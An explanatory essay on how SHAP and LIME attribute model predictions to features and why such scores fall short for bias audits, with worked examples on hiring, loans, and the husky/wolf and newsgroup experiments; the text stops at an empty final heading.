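# SHAP and LIME: what they show about deep learning models and where they fall short for bias audits

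## What a bias audit asks and what a feature score answers

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Each method takes a trained model and one input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and gives a score to every feature of the input, such as an income, a word or a patch of the image. The score is supposed to show how far that feature pushed the prediction up or down. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017. Both work on almost any kind of model, and auditors have started using them to look for discrimination by race, sex and other legally protected attributes.

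SHAP and LIME scores can help an auditor who wants to know how a trained model behaves. They don't show where its training data came from, who chose and labelled the examples, or who was left out.

### From labelled examples to a function nobody can read

A deep learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers start from examples, each of which pairs some features $x$ with a label $y$: a résumé, say, and the mark "suitable" or "unsuitable". A training program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs fall from the labels, and nudges every parameter in the direction that shrinks the gap. Then it does the same again, often millions of times. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the aim as finding the function $f$ that minimises

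$$E_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}\,[J(f(x),y)]$$

where $J$ measures the error on one example and $\hat{P}$ is the distribution of the training data. The formula has no term for the truth behind the label, and none for the population on which the model will later run. If $y$ records a recruiter's opinion, training fits the recruiter's opinion. If $\hat{P}$ contains few women, errors on women hardly move the average.

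Anyone with a copy of the finished model can run it, but almost nobody can understand how it works by reading its parameters. No single parameter stands for a feature such as "years of experience". A typical parameter multiplies an intermediate quantity that already mixes many features, and its effect depends on many other parameters. Some researchers instead build models simple enough to follow from the start. Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, contrasts these with post-hoc explanations, which describe the behaviour of a finished model without changing it. A post-hoc explanation that gives each feature one score is called an attribution.

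SHAP and LIME compute attributions by running the model many times on altered versions of one input and recording how the output changes. LIME then fits a simple model to those outputs, while SHAP divides the prediction among the features with a formula from game theory. Both methods are local, meaning that each attribution covers one prediction, so each applicant needs a separate one. Analysts often average the scores over many people, but the averages still describe the function the trained model computes. In this sense the methods are model-level. They don't use data-level information about how people chose, measured and labelled the training examples. SHAP does need background data, a sample of inputs used to fill in features it treats as unknown, and analysts often take that sample from the training set. But the sample supplies only feature values, without the labels or any record of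 how the examples were collected.

Suppose two firms train models that compute exactly the same function, one from careful records and the other from prejudiced ones. With the same settings and background data, SHAP will return the same scores for both models, and so will LIME, apart from some random variation. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish feature attribution, which includes SHAP and LIME, from training-data attribution. Feature attribution gives each feature $x_i$ a score $\phi_i(x)$ for its influence on the output $f(x)$. Training-data attribution gives each training example $x^{(j)}$ a score $\psi_j(x)$ for its influence on the same output, which requires going back to the training process.

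### Three questions about one hiring model

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. In a bias audit the criterion is some standard of non-discrimination, and under that heading auditors pursue three rather different questions:

- Do outcomes differ between groups?
- Which inputs drive the model's outputs?
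- Why did the model come to behave this way?

A hypothetical firm's model screens 100 men and 100 women for a job and advances 50 of the men and 30 of the women. To show that outcomes differ by sex, an auditor needs only the decisions and each applicant's sex, not an explanation of the model. The auditor can use a group metric, a number that compares how a model treats two groups. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) defines three common ones, including the disparate impact ratio and the statistical parity difference. The disparate impact ratio divides the disadvantaged group's selection rate by the privileged group's, here 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. American practice treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact (the "four-fifths rule"), so the model fails this test. The statistical parity difference subtracts the privileged group's rate from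 the disadvantaged group's, here 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20.

The equal opportunity difference needs more care because it compares the shares the model advanced only among people whose true label is favourable. Suppose the firm's recruiters rated 60 of the men and 36 of the women as suitable, and the model advanced 45 of those men and 27 of those women. Both shares are 75 per cent, so the difference is zero and the model looks fair on this metric. But suppose the recruiters judged the men correctly and underrated another 24 women, all of whom the model turned away. The model then advanced only 27 of 60 capable women, or 45 per cent, and the difference based on actual ability is −0.30. An auditor who relied on the recruiters' ratings would repeat their error and miss this gap.

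The choice of population also affects an audit's result. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4 million real applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor's algorithms. Earlier work had pooled a vendor's data and found minimal adverse impact. But when they analysed each position separately, 25.87 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 14.74 per cent of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Regulators still tend to ask for group metrics. Cen and Alur report that the rules under New York City's law on automated hiring tools require auditors to calculate selection rates, scoring rates, median scores and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Auditors may examine other aspects of the tool, but the rules don't require it.

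These group metrics don't show which features the model responds to. To investigate that, the auditor could compute an attribution for one rejected woman, which might assign −0.15 to a two-year gap in her employment and +0.06 to her degree. The gap is worth following up because, if women in the applicant pool have more such gaps than men, it may work as a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute.

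Inferring fairness from feature scores is much less reliable. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found that some researchers treat a low score on a sensitive feature as a guarantee of equal selection rates. A low score is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal rates. Other features can carry the same information as sex, so a model that doesn't use sex can still select men and women at different rates. And where groups differ in their average qualifications on paper, equal selection rates may require the model to use the sensitive feature.

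A large score on a protected feature also does not mean that the feature changed the decision. Barach tested this on census income records by measuring what share of each person's total attribution came from protected features. The test was whether that share identified the decisions that flipped when a program reset those features to the privileged group's values. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the share scored 0.265. Someone far below the decision threshold can have a large protected share and still get the same result after the reset, while a small contribution can be enough to keep someone near the threshold from passing it. Barach's own measure, the change in the model's score after the reset, scored 0.963, but this is partly because the same reset defines which decisions count as biased.

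Neither the 50-to-30 split nor the −0.15 explains why the model gives lower scores to people with employment gaps. Recruiters may have disliked gaps and given low ratings regardless of ability. The training data may have included only a dozen people with gaps, who happened to be weak candidates. Or people with gaps may really have done worse in the job. Any of these causes could produce the same model and therefore the same attribution, but the first calls for new labels, the second for more data, and the third for a debate about whether the firm may use the feature at all. Telling them apart requires the training data and some record of how it was produced.

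Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two invented engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, and the results improve. Her colleague finds that his model rarely predicts that female job candidates are suitable, so he also collects more data on women, but the results don't change. Her remedy worked because her data had included too few women, whereas his labels were human ratings that already disfavoured women, and the new ratings from the same source had the same bias.

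Amazon's experimental recruiting tool raised all three questions. Dastin (2018) interviewed five people familiar with the project for *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool's ratings for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral, which is a finding about outcomes. The tool marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". These are findings about inputs, and a good attribution method might well have produced them. Amazon edited the programs to neutralise the terms, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the programs wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

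Dastin attributes the bias to the training data, ten years of résumés that came mostly from men, but that is probably only part of the cause. A shortage of women in the data would not by itself make the word "women's" count against an applicant. The outcome the models learned to predict must also have been less common among résumés with the word. Dastin does not say what that outcome was, so the origin of the bias is partly a guess even in this much-cited case.

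### Where bias enters the data

"Biased data" covers several distinct faults, and Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase for that reason. Five matter most here.

- Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome that matters. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a file of arrests overstates crime in those neighbourhoods.
- Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the cases in the training data and those the model will meet. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, come from the United States and 2.1 per cent from India.
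- Proxies let a protected attribute in by another door, as when the name of an all-women's college gives away an applicant's sex.
- Shortcuts are patterns that predict the label in the training data but that nobody meant the model to use. If a firm scanned the résumés of its past hires and downloaded all the others, the scanner's grey border predicts "hired".
- Measurement can be worse for one group. Supervisors who watch some factory workers more closely will record more of those workers' mistakes.

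Accurate data can be a problem too. In the census records that Barach used, 30.4 per cent of men and 10.9 per cent of women have incomes above 50,000 dollars. If those figures are right, better sampling or labelling won't remove the gap, and whether a model should reproduce it is a question of values. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias.

Feature scores can reveal some of these faults but may miss others. A proxy or a shortcut is an input, or part of one, so it can receive a high score, and an auditor who recognises the college or the grey border has found a fault. Label bias lies in the target and has no input of its own, so a model that has learned the recruiters' prejudice may still show sensible-looking scores on experience and education. A group missing from the sample also leaves no feature to score.

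### What the auditor can get at

The questions an auditor can pursue depend on the auditor's access. Auditors usually distinguish black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access to the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal tests. For a bias audit, it helps to separate the data from the records of how they were produced.

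| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Compare outcomes, given applicants' group membership; run LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP | The model's internals and the data behind it |
| Model weights | Also trace internal computations and retrain the model on new examples | Where the labels came from |
| Training data | Count groups, compare labels between them, look for errors | How the finished model behaves |
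| Records of how the data were made | Learn who gave the labels, on what instructions, and which cases they excluded | How much any of this affected the model |

Cen and Alur argue that queries are the minimum for a meaningful audit because they give evidence about the system in use. Training data alone cannot do that, because the same data can produce models that differ widely in accuracy and fairness, depending on the architecture and the learning algorithm. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but consider them far from sufficient. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) starts from this risk and designs query-based audits for a model owner who may be hiding unfairness.

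The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also say that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions or practices. On why a model behaves as it does, Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument, because no number of queries can distinguish two development histories that produced the same function. Access to the weights is of limited help. It shows more about how the function works but little about where its training labels came from.

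Outsiders rarely get to choose how they audit a system. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the typical claimant as having fewer resources than the developer and limited or no access to the system. This partly explains the appeal of SHAP and LIME, which require few resources and little access.

Even a complete copy of the training data may not explain the bias in it. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) concede that an explanation tool "cannot know how the data was collected", though it could expose imbalances if given the data. They give the example of a bank owner whose prejudice kept minority applicants from getting loans, so the bank's files hold too little evidence that those applicants could have repaid. An auditor can count the few minority borrowers in the files, but to learn why there are so few,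 she has to examine how the bank decided whom to refuse.

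## Huskies, wolves and newsgroups: how LIME works

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed LIME to work on any classifier, regardless of its internal workings. A deep network's function is usually too complex to summarise as a whole, but close to one particular input it may be nearly linear, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. LIME therefore fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the network's outputs on altered copies of that input, and uses the surrogate's weights as the explanation.

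### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a classifier looks at a photograph of a husky and gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9. LIME explains that number in five steps.

1. It cuts the input into pieces that a person can recognise. In a photograph these are superpixels, connected patches of similar colour, and in a text they are words. The model itself may work with something quite different, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words.
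2. It makes altered copies by hiding a random selection of the pieces. Each copy has a row of ones and zeros, $z'$, with a 1 for every visible piece and a 0 for every hidden one.
3. It runs the model on each copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It gives each copy a sample weight, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls: a copy at distance $\sigma$ counts 0.37 times as much as the original, and one at distance $2\sigma$ only 0.02 times.
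5. It selects $K$ pieces, perhaps six or ten, and fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from those pieces alone. Copies with larger sample weights have more influence on the fit.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

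Here $f$ is the complex model, $g$ a candidate surrogate and $G$ the family of possible surrogates, in this case linear models. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared differences between the two models' outputs, each multiplied by the copy's sample weight, so even large errors on distant copies add little to it. $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For a linear model it is zero if the model uses at most $K$ pieces and infinite if it uses more. Without this penalty, the best fit might spread its weights over hundreds of words, too many for anyone to read. Finding the best set of $K$ pieces exactly would take too long, so LIME approximates it with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and then refits the selected pieces by weighted least squares.

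The released software differs from the 2016 paper in some details that matter. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) lists the software's defaults for photographs. The program makes 1,000 copies of the photograph and, in each copy, independently hides each patch with a probability of one half. It fills a hidden patch with the patch's own average colour, where the 2016 paper used grey. It keeps all the patches in the regression, adds a constant term, and shows the user the five or so patches with the largest positive weights.

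LIME needs another way to hide values in loan files and other tables, because it can't simply remove a person's income. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the usual solution. LIME takes a sample of training records and divides each column into four bins with equal numbers of people. It then creates new records with values from all the bins, and marks a column 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the applicant's and 0 if it doesn't. The weight on income is the estimated effect of having an income in the applicant's bin rather than in another one.

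### Two patches, snow and animal

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a photograph divided into only two patches, which has four possible copies. The table gives the outputs of two invented models and two sets of sample weights.

| Visible patches | Model A: P(wolf) | Model B: P(wolf) | Equal sample weights | Weights favouring near copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and animal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
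| Snow only | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Animal only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

In model A, showing the snow adds 0.7 to the output whether or not the animal is visible, and showing the animal always adds 0.1. The surrogate $0.1 + 0.7\,\text{snow} + 0.1\,\text{animal}$ reproduces all four outputs exactly, so LIME scores the snow 0.7 and the animal 0.1 regardless of the sample weights.

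Model B needs both patches to output "wolf", and no linear model can reproduce that. With equal sample weights, the best fit is $-0.1 + 0.4\,\text{snow} + 0.4\,\text{animal}$, which misses every output by 0.2. If samples closer to the original photograph get more weight, the best fit becomes $-0.43 + 0.64\,\text{snow} + 0.64\,\text{animal}$. This fit is closer to the model on the full photograph and much further off on the blank one, which now has little weight. Changing the neighbourhood has raised the snow's score from 0.4 to 0.64, even though the model is the same.

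Both scores are valid. Hiding the snow in the full photograph lowers model B's output by 0.8, and hiding it when the animal is already hidden doesn't change the output. The average of the two effects is 0.4. As the sample weight of the blank photograph shrinks towards zero, the snow score rises towards 0.8. An auditor needs to know the neighbourhood to interpret a score such as "snow: 0.64".

The surrogate in this example also gives an output of −0.43 for the blank photograph, which can't be a probability. Its scores add up to 1.28, although the model's output never changes by more than 0.8. Kernel SHAP runs much the same regression, but weights the samples so that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full and blank photographs.

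### Which predictions to read

An auditor may have a hundred thousand predictions to check and only an afternoon. Ribeiro and colleagues' answer is SP-LIME (the letters stand for "submodular pick"), which chooses a small set of cases to show. It explains every case in a collection and puts the absolute weights in a table $W$, with a row for each case and a column for each word. Each word $j$ then gets an importance

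$$I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

so that words used in many explanations count for more. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME starts with the case that covers most and keeps adding whichever case raises coverage most, until it has as many as the user is willing to read.

Suppose two messages are both explained by the words "Posting" and "Host", and a third by "God" and "church". Once SP-LIME has picked one of the first two, it picks the third next, because the other would add no new words. Finding the best set of messages is computationally hard, but this greedy method always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

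SP-LIME gives a word that matters in 400 explanations ten times the importance of one that matters just as much in only four, so a bias auditor may never see a feature that decides the cases of a small minority. Running SP-LIME separately on each group would help. The 2016 paper also doesn't fully work out how to apply the method to photographs, where a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in the next.

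### "Posting", "Host" and "Re"

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. They trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It classified 94 per cent of held-out messages correctly.

LIME's explanation of one message put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion and come largely from the headers that software adds to messages. A count in the training data showed why the classifier had picked up "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the examples, 99 per cent of them labelled atheism. This shortcut worked very well on messages from the same newsgroups. The held-out messages came from those newsgroups too, so the accuracy test did not reveal the problem.

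Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class to test the classifier on new data. Its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the suspect words by hand.

| | Held-out newsgroup messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Classifier trained on cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

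The worse of the two classifiers had the higher held-out accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to choose the better one after reading six explanations of six words each from both classifiers. Most chose correctly, and they did better when SP-LIME had selected the messages than when the messages were chosen at random. But most workers also chose correctly with explanations from a much cruder method, which deletes the most influential words until the prediction flips. Some of their success therefore came from seeing any reasonable list of words, rather than from LIME in particular.

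In a follow-up, workers marked words for deletion and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Ten people started, and three rounds produced 250 classifiers, each taking about eleven minutes of human work. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the fault was not evident from the raw data. That is probably right for someone reading messages one by one, but a table of words by class would have quickly revealed the 99-to-1 split. LIME showed that the classifier relied on the word, which such a table would not have done. The 22 and 99 per cent figures came from a count that required the training data, since no explanation of a prediction contains them. Deleting the headers wasn't enough to repair the classifier, because it then picked up the names of frequent posters.

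### The husky experiment

The best-known result in the 2016 paper comes from a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained badly. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on image features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

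Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning each saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labelled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which left the influential patches visible, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

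| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large change for a small study, and fair evidence that LIME can help people notice a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence about audits. The study had no comparison group, so some students may have worked out the answer just by looking at the same ten pictures again. Nearly half had already suspected the snow. The researchers had also planted a flaw that is easy to see and name once someone points it out. Harder tests, in which users don't know what flaw to look for, come later, with medical images.

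The explanations showed which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not which property of that part mattered. A highlighted strip of snow is equally consistent with a classifier that detects snow and one that detects brightness near the bottom edge. The scoring accepted either answer, but a developer would need to know which was right to fix the model. Looking through the 20 training photographs would have explained how the fault arose, but LIME does not examine them.

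### When the settings change the answer

Experiments and proofs support LIME's explanations of simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so that the explanations could be checked, and LIME identified more than 90 per cent of the words the classifiers used. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model being explained is linear, LIME's weights for tabular data are proportional to the model's slopes and stabilise as the number of samples grows. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports similarly favourable results for linear models and simple decision trees.

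Garreau and von Luxburg's proof also exposed a problem with the kernel width. They took the model $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ and added eight features that have no effect on its output. At a width of 1, LIME gave the first two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, and the rest roughly zero. It identified the right features, but nothing in the model explains why their weights differ in size. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's weight fell to zero. A feature's weight depends on the difference between the model's average output for values inside the person's bin and its average for values outside it. The kernel width changes both averages, and at certain widths they are equal.

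An audit could run into the same trouble with a protected attribute or a proxy. The figure of 0.53 is specific to this example, and Garreau and von Luxburg used a slightly simplified LIME, but they found no principled rule for choosing a safe width. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about how to set it. The choice also matters more for some people than for others. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) gives an example with one relevant feature, where a small and a large width produce the same weights well inside a class but considerably different weights near the boundary between classes. In a lending audit, the people near the boundary are the applicants who were narrowly rejected, and they are rather likely to be the ones who complain.

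Random sampling adds a different kind of uncertainty, because two runs on the same input use different altered copies. *Green LIME* calls the resulting instability the most frequent criticism of the method. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 explanations of one breast-cancer prediction, each using 1,000 samples and listing the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently. In *GLIME* (2023), Tan, Tian and Li ran LIME twice on one photograph with 16,384 samples per run. The overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4, where 1 means identical.

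Tan and colleagues traced this to sample weights that are nearly zero. They measured distance as the 2016 paper suggests for images, with a kernel width of 0.25. With these settings, a copy that hides ten of a photograph's 20 patches has a sample weight of about $10^{-70}$. Almost every copy is then useless, and the penalty that keeps the regression weights small dominates the fit. But the released software measures distance differently by default, and under Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for that distance, the same copy has a sample weight of 0.50. The GLIME result is therefore a serious warning about one combination of settings, but it doesn't show what every LIME user gets. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports much better agreement between runs. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, with the patches held fixed, the rankings of the top ten patches had an average concordance of 0.889 out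 of 1.

An auditor can easily detect this kind of instability by running LIME ten times and comparing the results. Better sampling can partly fix it. Tan and colleagues draw copies close to the original, instead of drawing them anywhere and then discounting most of them, and their explanations settled after 200 to 400 samples. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) accepts that such methods improve stability but argues that they don't eliminate the problem. Better sampling also only makes LIME converge faster on the answer for a given neighbourhood. In the snow example, the score moved from 0.4 to 0.64 even though there was no randomness.

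### Patches, fill colours and invented people

The way LIME divides a picture can hide a shortcut. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) worked with scanned invoices, budgets and forms. Many of these documents carry identification codes that give away the category, and earlier research had shown that classifiers rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues explained 60 predictions twice, once with patches drawn around blocks of text and once with SLIC, a standard program for dividing photographs into patches. With text blocks, the code was the most important patch in 15 documents. With SLIC, it fell outside the top five in 10 of those 15, at an average rank of about 39, because SLIC had merged the small code with the blank paper around it.

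The choice of patches also affected stability. On a scale where 1 means repeated runs rank the patches identically, Quickshift, LIME's default program for photographs, scored 0.43, SLIC 0.79 and the text blocks 0.93. Cutting the page into smaller patches does not fix this, because the fine grids that Telnoff and colleagues tried were less stable than SLIC. Their results support using patches that match the things a person would want to ask about, but choosing them requires some idea of what the model might be using.

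A cue that covers many patches can also look weaker than it is. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if it finds a certain shape and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies across $p$ patches and the kernel is wide, each patch gets a score of about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is a half for two patches and a sixteenth for five. The same calculation gives the same scores for a detector that needs only one of the $p$ patches, because hiding one usually leaves another visible and the output doesn't change. Each piece of a snowy background cut into a dozen patches could therefore get a tiny score.

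LIME's default settings can also hide the importance of snow. LIME fills a hidden patch with its average colour, which for clean snow is close to the original. The classifier may still detect snow in the patch, and the score will then be close to zero. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that, more generally, an important patch can get no score if its replacement looks too much like it. Tan and colleagues compared six fill colours and found that the choice often changed which patch ranked highest, even with more than 2,000 samples.

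With tables, many of the altered copies describe people who don't exist. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises LIME's usual sampling for ignoring the dependence between features, so that an invented record may combine an age of 19 with a widow's pension. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added random noise to five numerical columns of census data, and about 73 per cent of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that a capital gain can't be negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between the columns did no better. This test used simple noise generators rather than LIME itself, but it shows how easily altering records can produce impossible ones.

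Ribeiro and colleagues sensibly suggest telling users how well the surrogate fits, but this gives little help in choosing between explanations. In Burger's experiments, changes in sampling altered the weights without a comparable change in the quality of the fit. Averaging the error over the neighbourhood can also hide larger errors close to the point that a local explanation is supposed to describe. Burger fitted simple surrogates around 50 points on the boundary between two classes in an artificial problem with two features. Their mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109 close to the point.

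### The sepia photograph

LIME can't explain some kinds of behaviour, however carefully the user sets the width, the samples and the fill. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every patch of such a photograph is equally sepia, so the presence or absence of patches can't explain the prediction. LIME will still return a score for each patch, and a user who doesn't know about the sepia rule may well attribute the prediction to a hat or motor car in the highest-scoring patch.

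An auditor who suspected that the sepia tone affected the prediction could convert the photograph to neutral grey and run the model again. She could also add "sepia" to LIME's list of features and switch it on and off like a patch, but both tests require her to think of the tone first.

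## A loan score: how SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides all of it among the features, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing what a group of players earns together. SHAP's scores therefore add up to that difference, while LIME's don't have to add up to any particular total, as the two-patch photograph showed.

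### Five dollars among three men

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and checked Shapley's rule against people's sense of fair credit. In one test story, three men, here called Al, Ben and Carl, win one dollar for each question the best scorer among them gets right. Al gets five right, Ben four and Carl none, so together they win $5.

Suppose the men join the team one at a time. If Al joins before Ben, Al adds $5 and Ben adds nothing. If Ben joins before Al, Ben adds $4 and Al adds $1. Carl never adds anything. Averaged over all six orders, Al adds $3, Ben $2 and Carl $0, and these averages are their Shapley values. They add up to $5 because the men's additions total $5 in every order.

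For a set $F$ of $M$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$S$ is a group of players who have already joined, and the value function $v(S)$ is what that group earns on its own. The term in brackets is what player $i$ adds to the group. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three players, it is 1/3 if neither of the others has joined, 1/3 if both have, and 1/6 for each of the two cases where only one has.

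Lundberg and Lee gave this story to 52 people and a second one, about symptoms and a sickness score, to 30. The participants' divisions agreed much better with Shapley values than with the scores from LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. This is decent evidence that people find the rule fair. But the participants knew the payoff rule and had at most three players to consider, so the study provides little evidence about whether SHAP helps people understand a deep network.

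### One score, two answers

Suppose a lender gives each applicant the score

$$f = 0.8 - 0.3 \times \text{postcode flag}$$

where the flag is 1 for postcodes on a list of risky areas and 0 for all others. Half of applicants have the flag, so the average score is 0.65. Applicants also belong to one of two groups, A and B. The formula doesn't use group membership, but 90 per cent of flagged applicants belong to group A and 90 per cent of unflagged ones to group B. An auditor wants to explain the score of a flagged applicant from group A. It is 0.5, which is 0.15 below average. The auditor has records of group membership and includes it as a second feature, to see whether it gets any of the −0.15.

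In the quiz, it was obvious what happened without Al: nobody gave his answers. It is less obvious what the lender's formula should output without a postcode. The value function has to settle this, and SHAP comes in two main versions that settle it differently. Marginal SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from the background data, regardless of the known ones. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values that go together with the known ones:

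$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

where $x_S$ stands for the applicant's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for randomly drawn values of the rest. For the loan, the two versions differ in one cell of the table.

| What $v$ takes as known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Postcode flag | 0.50 | 0.50 |
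| Group | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If we know only that the applicant is in group A, marginal SHAP still draws her postcode from all applicants, half of whom have the flag. Conditional SHAP draws it from members of group A, 90 per cent of whom have the flag, and gets 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.53.

SHAP can add two features in two orders. In marginal SHAP, the postcode lowers the score by 0.15 in both orders and the group never changes it, so the postcode gets −0.15 and the group gets 0. In conditional SHAP, if the postcode comes first, it still accounts for all of the −0.15. But if the group comes first, it lowers the expected score by 0.12, from 0.65 to 0.53, and the postcode lowers it by the remaining 0.03. Averaging the two orders gives −0.09 for the postcode and −0.06 for the group, which add up to −0.15, the same total as in marginal SHAP.

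### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Lundberg and Lee argued for Shapley values from three properties that they wanted any attribution to have.

- Local accuracy: the base value $\phi_0$ and the scores add up to the prediction. For the loan, 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input under explanation gets a score of zero. A word that doesn't occur in a message can't receive credit for how a model classified it.
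- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset of the others, its score must not fall.

They then stated a theorem that only Shapley values have all three properties among attribution methods that give each feature one score and add the scores up. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

The theorem also needs a symmetry condition, meaning that features with identical contributions get identical scores. Without it, Shapley values are not the only attribution with all three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found another, which adds the features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. They took the model $x_1 x_2 x_3$, in which each feature is nearly always 0, and explained the rare input where all three are 1. The fixed order gives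 nearly all the credit to whichever feature comes last, while Shapley values give each a third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness with a condition of this kind added.

Even after the repair, the theorem has a larger limitation, because it identifies one correct division for each value function but gives no reason to prefer one value function over another. The division is −0.15 and 0 with the marginal column of the table, and −0.09 and −0.06 with the conditional column. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of value functions in use makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a defence of any particular SHAP score. That seems right, although the theorem still has some use, because it rules out arbitrary divisions once an analyst has chosen and defended a value function.

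### Looking for a proxy

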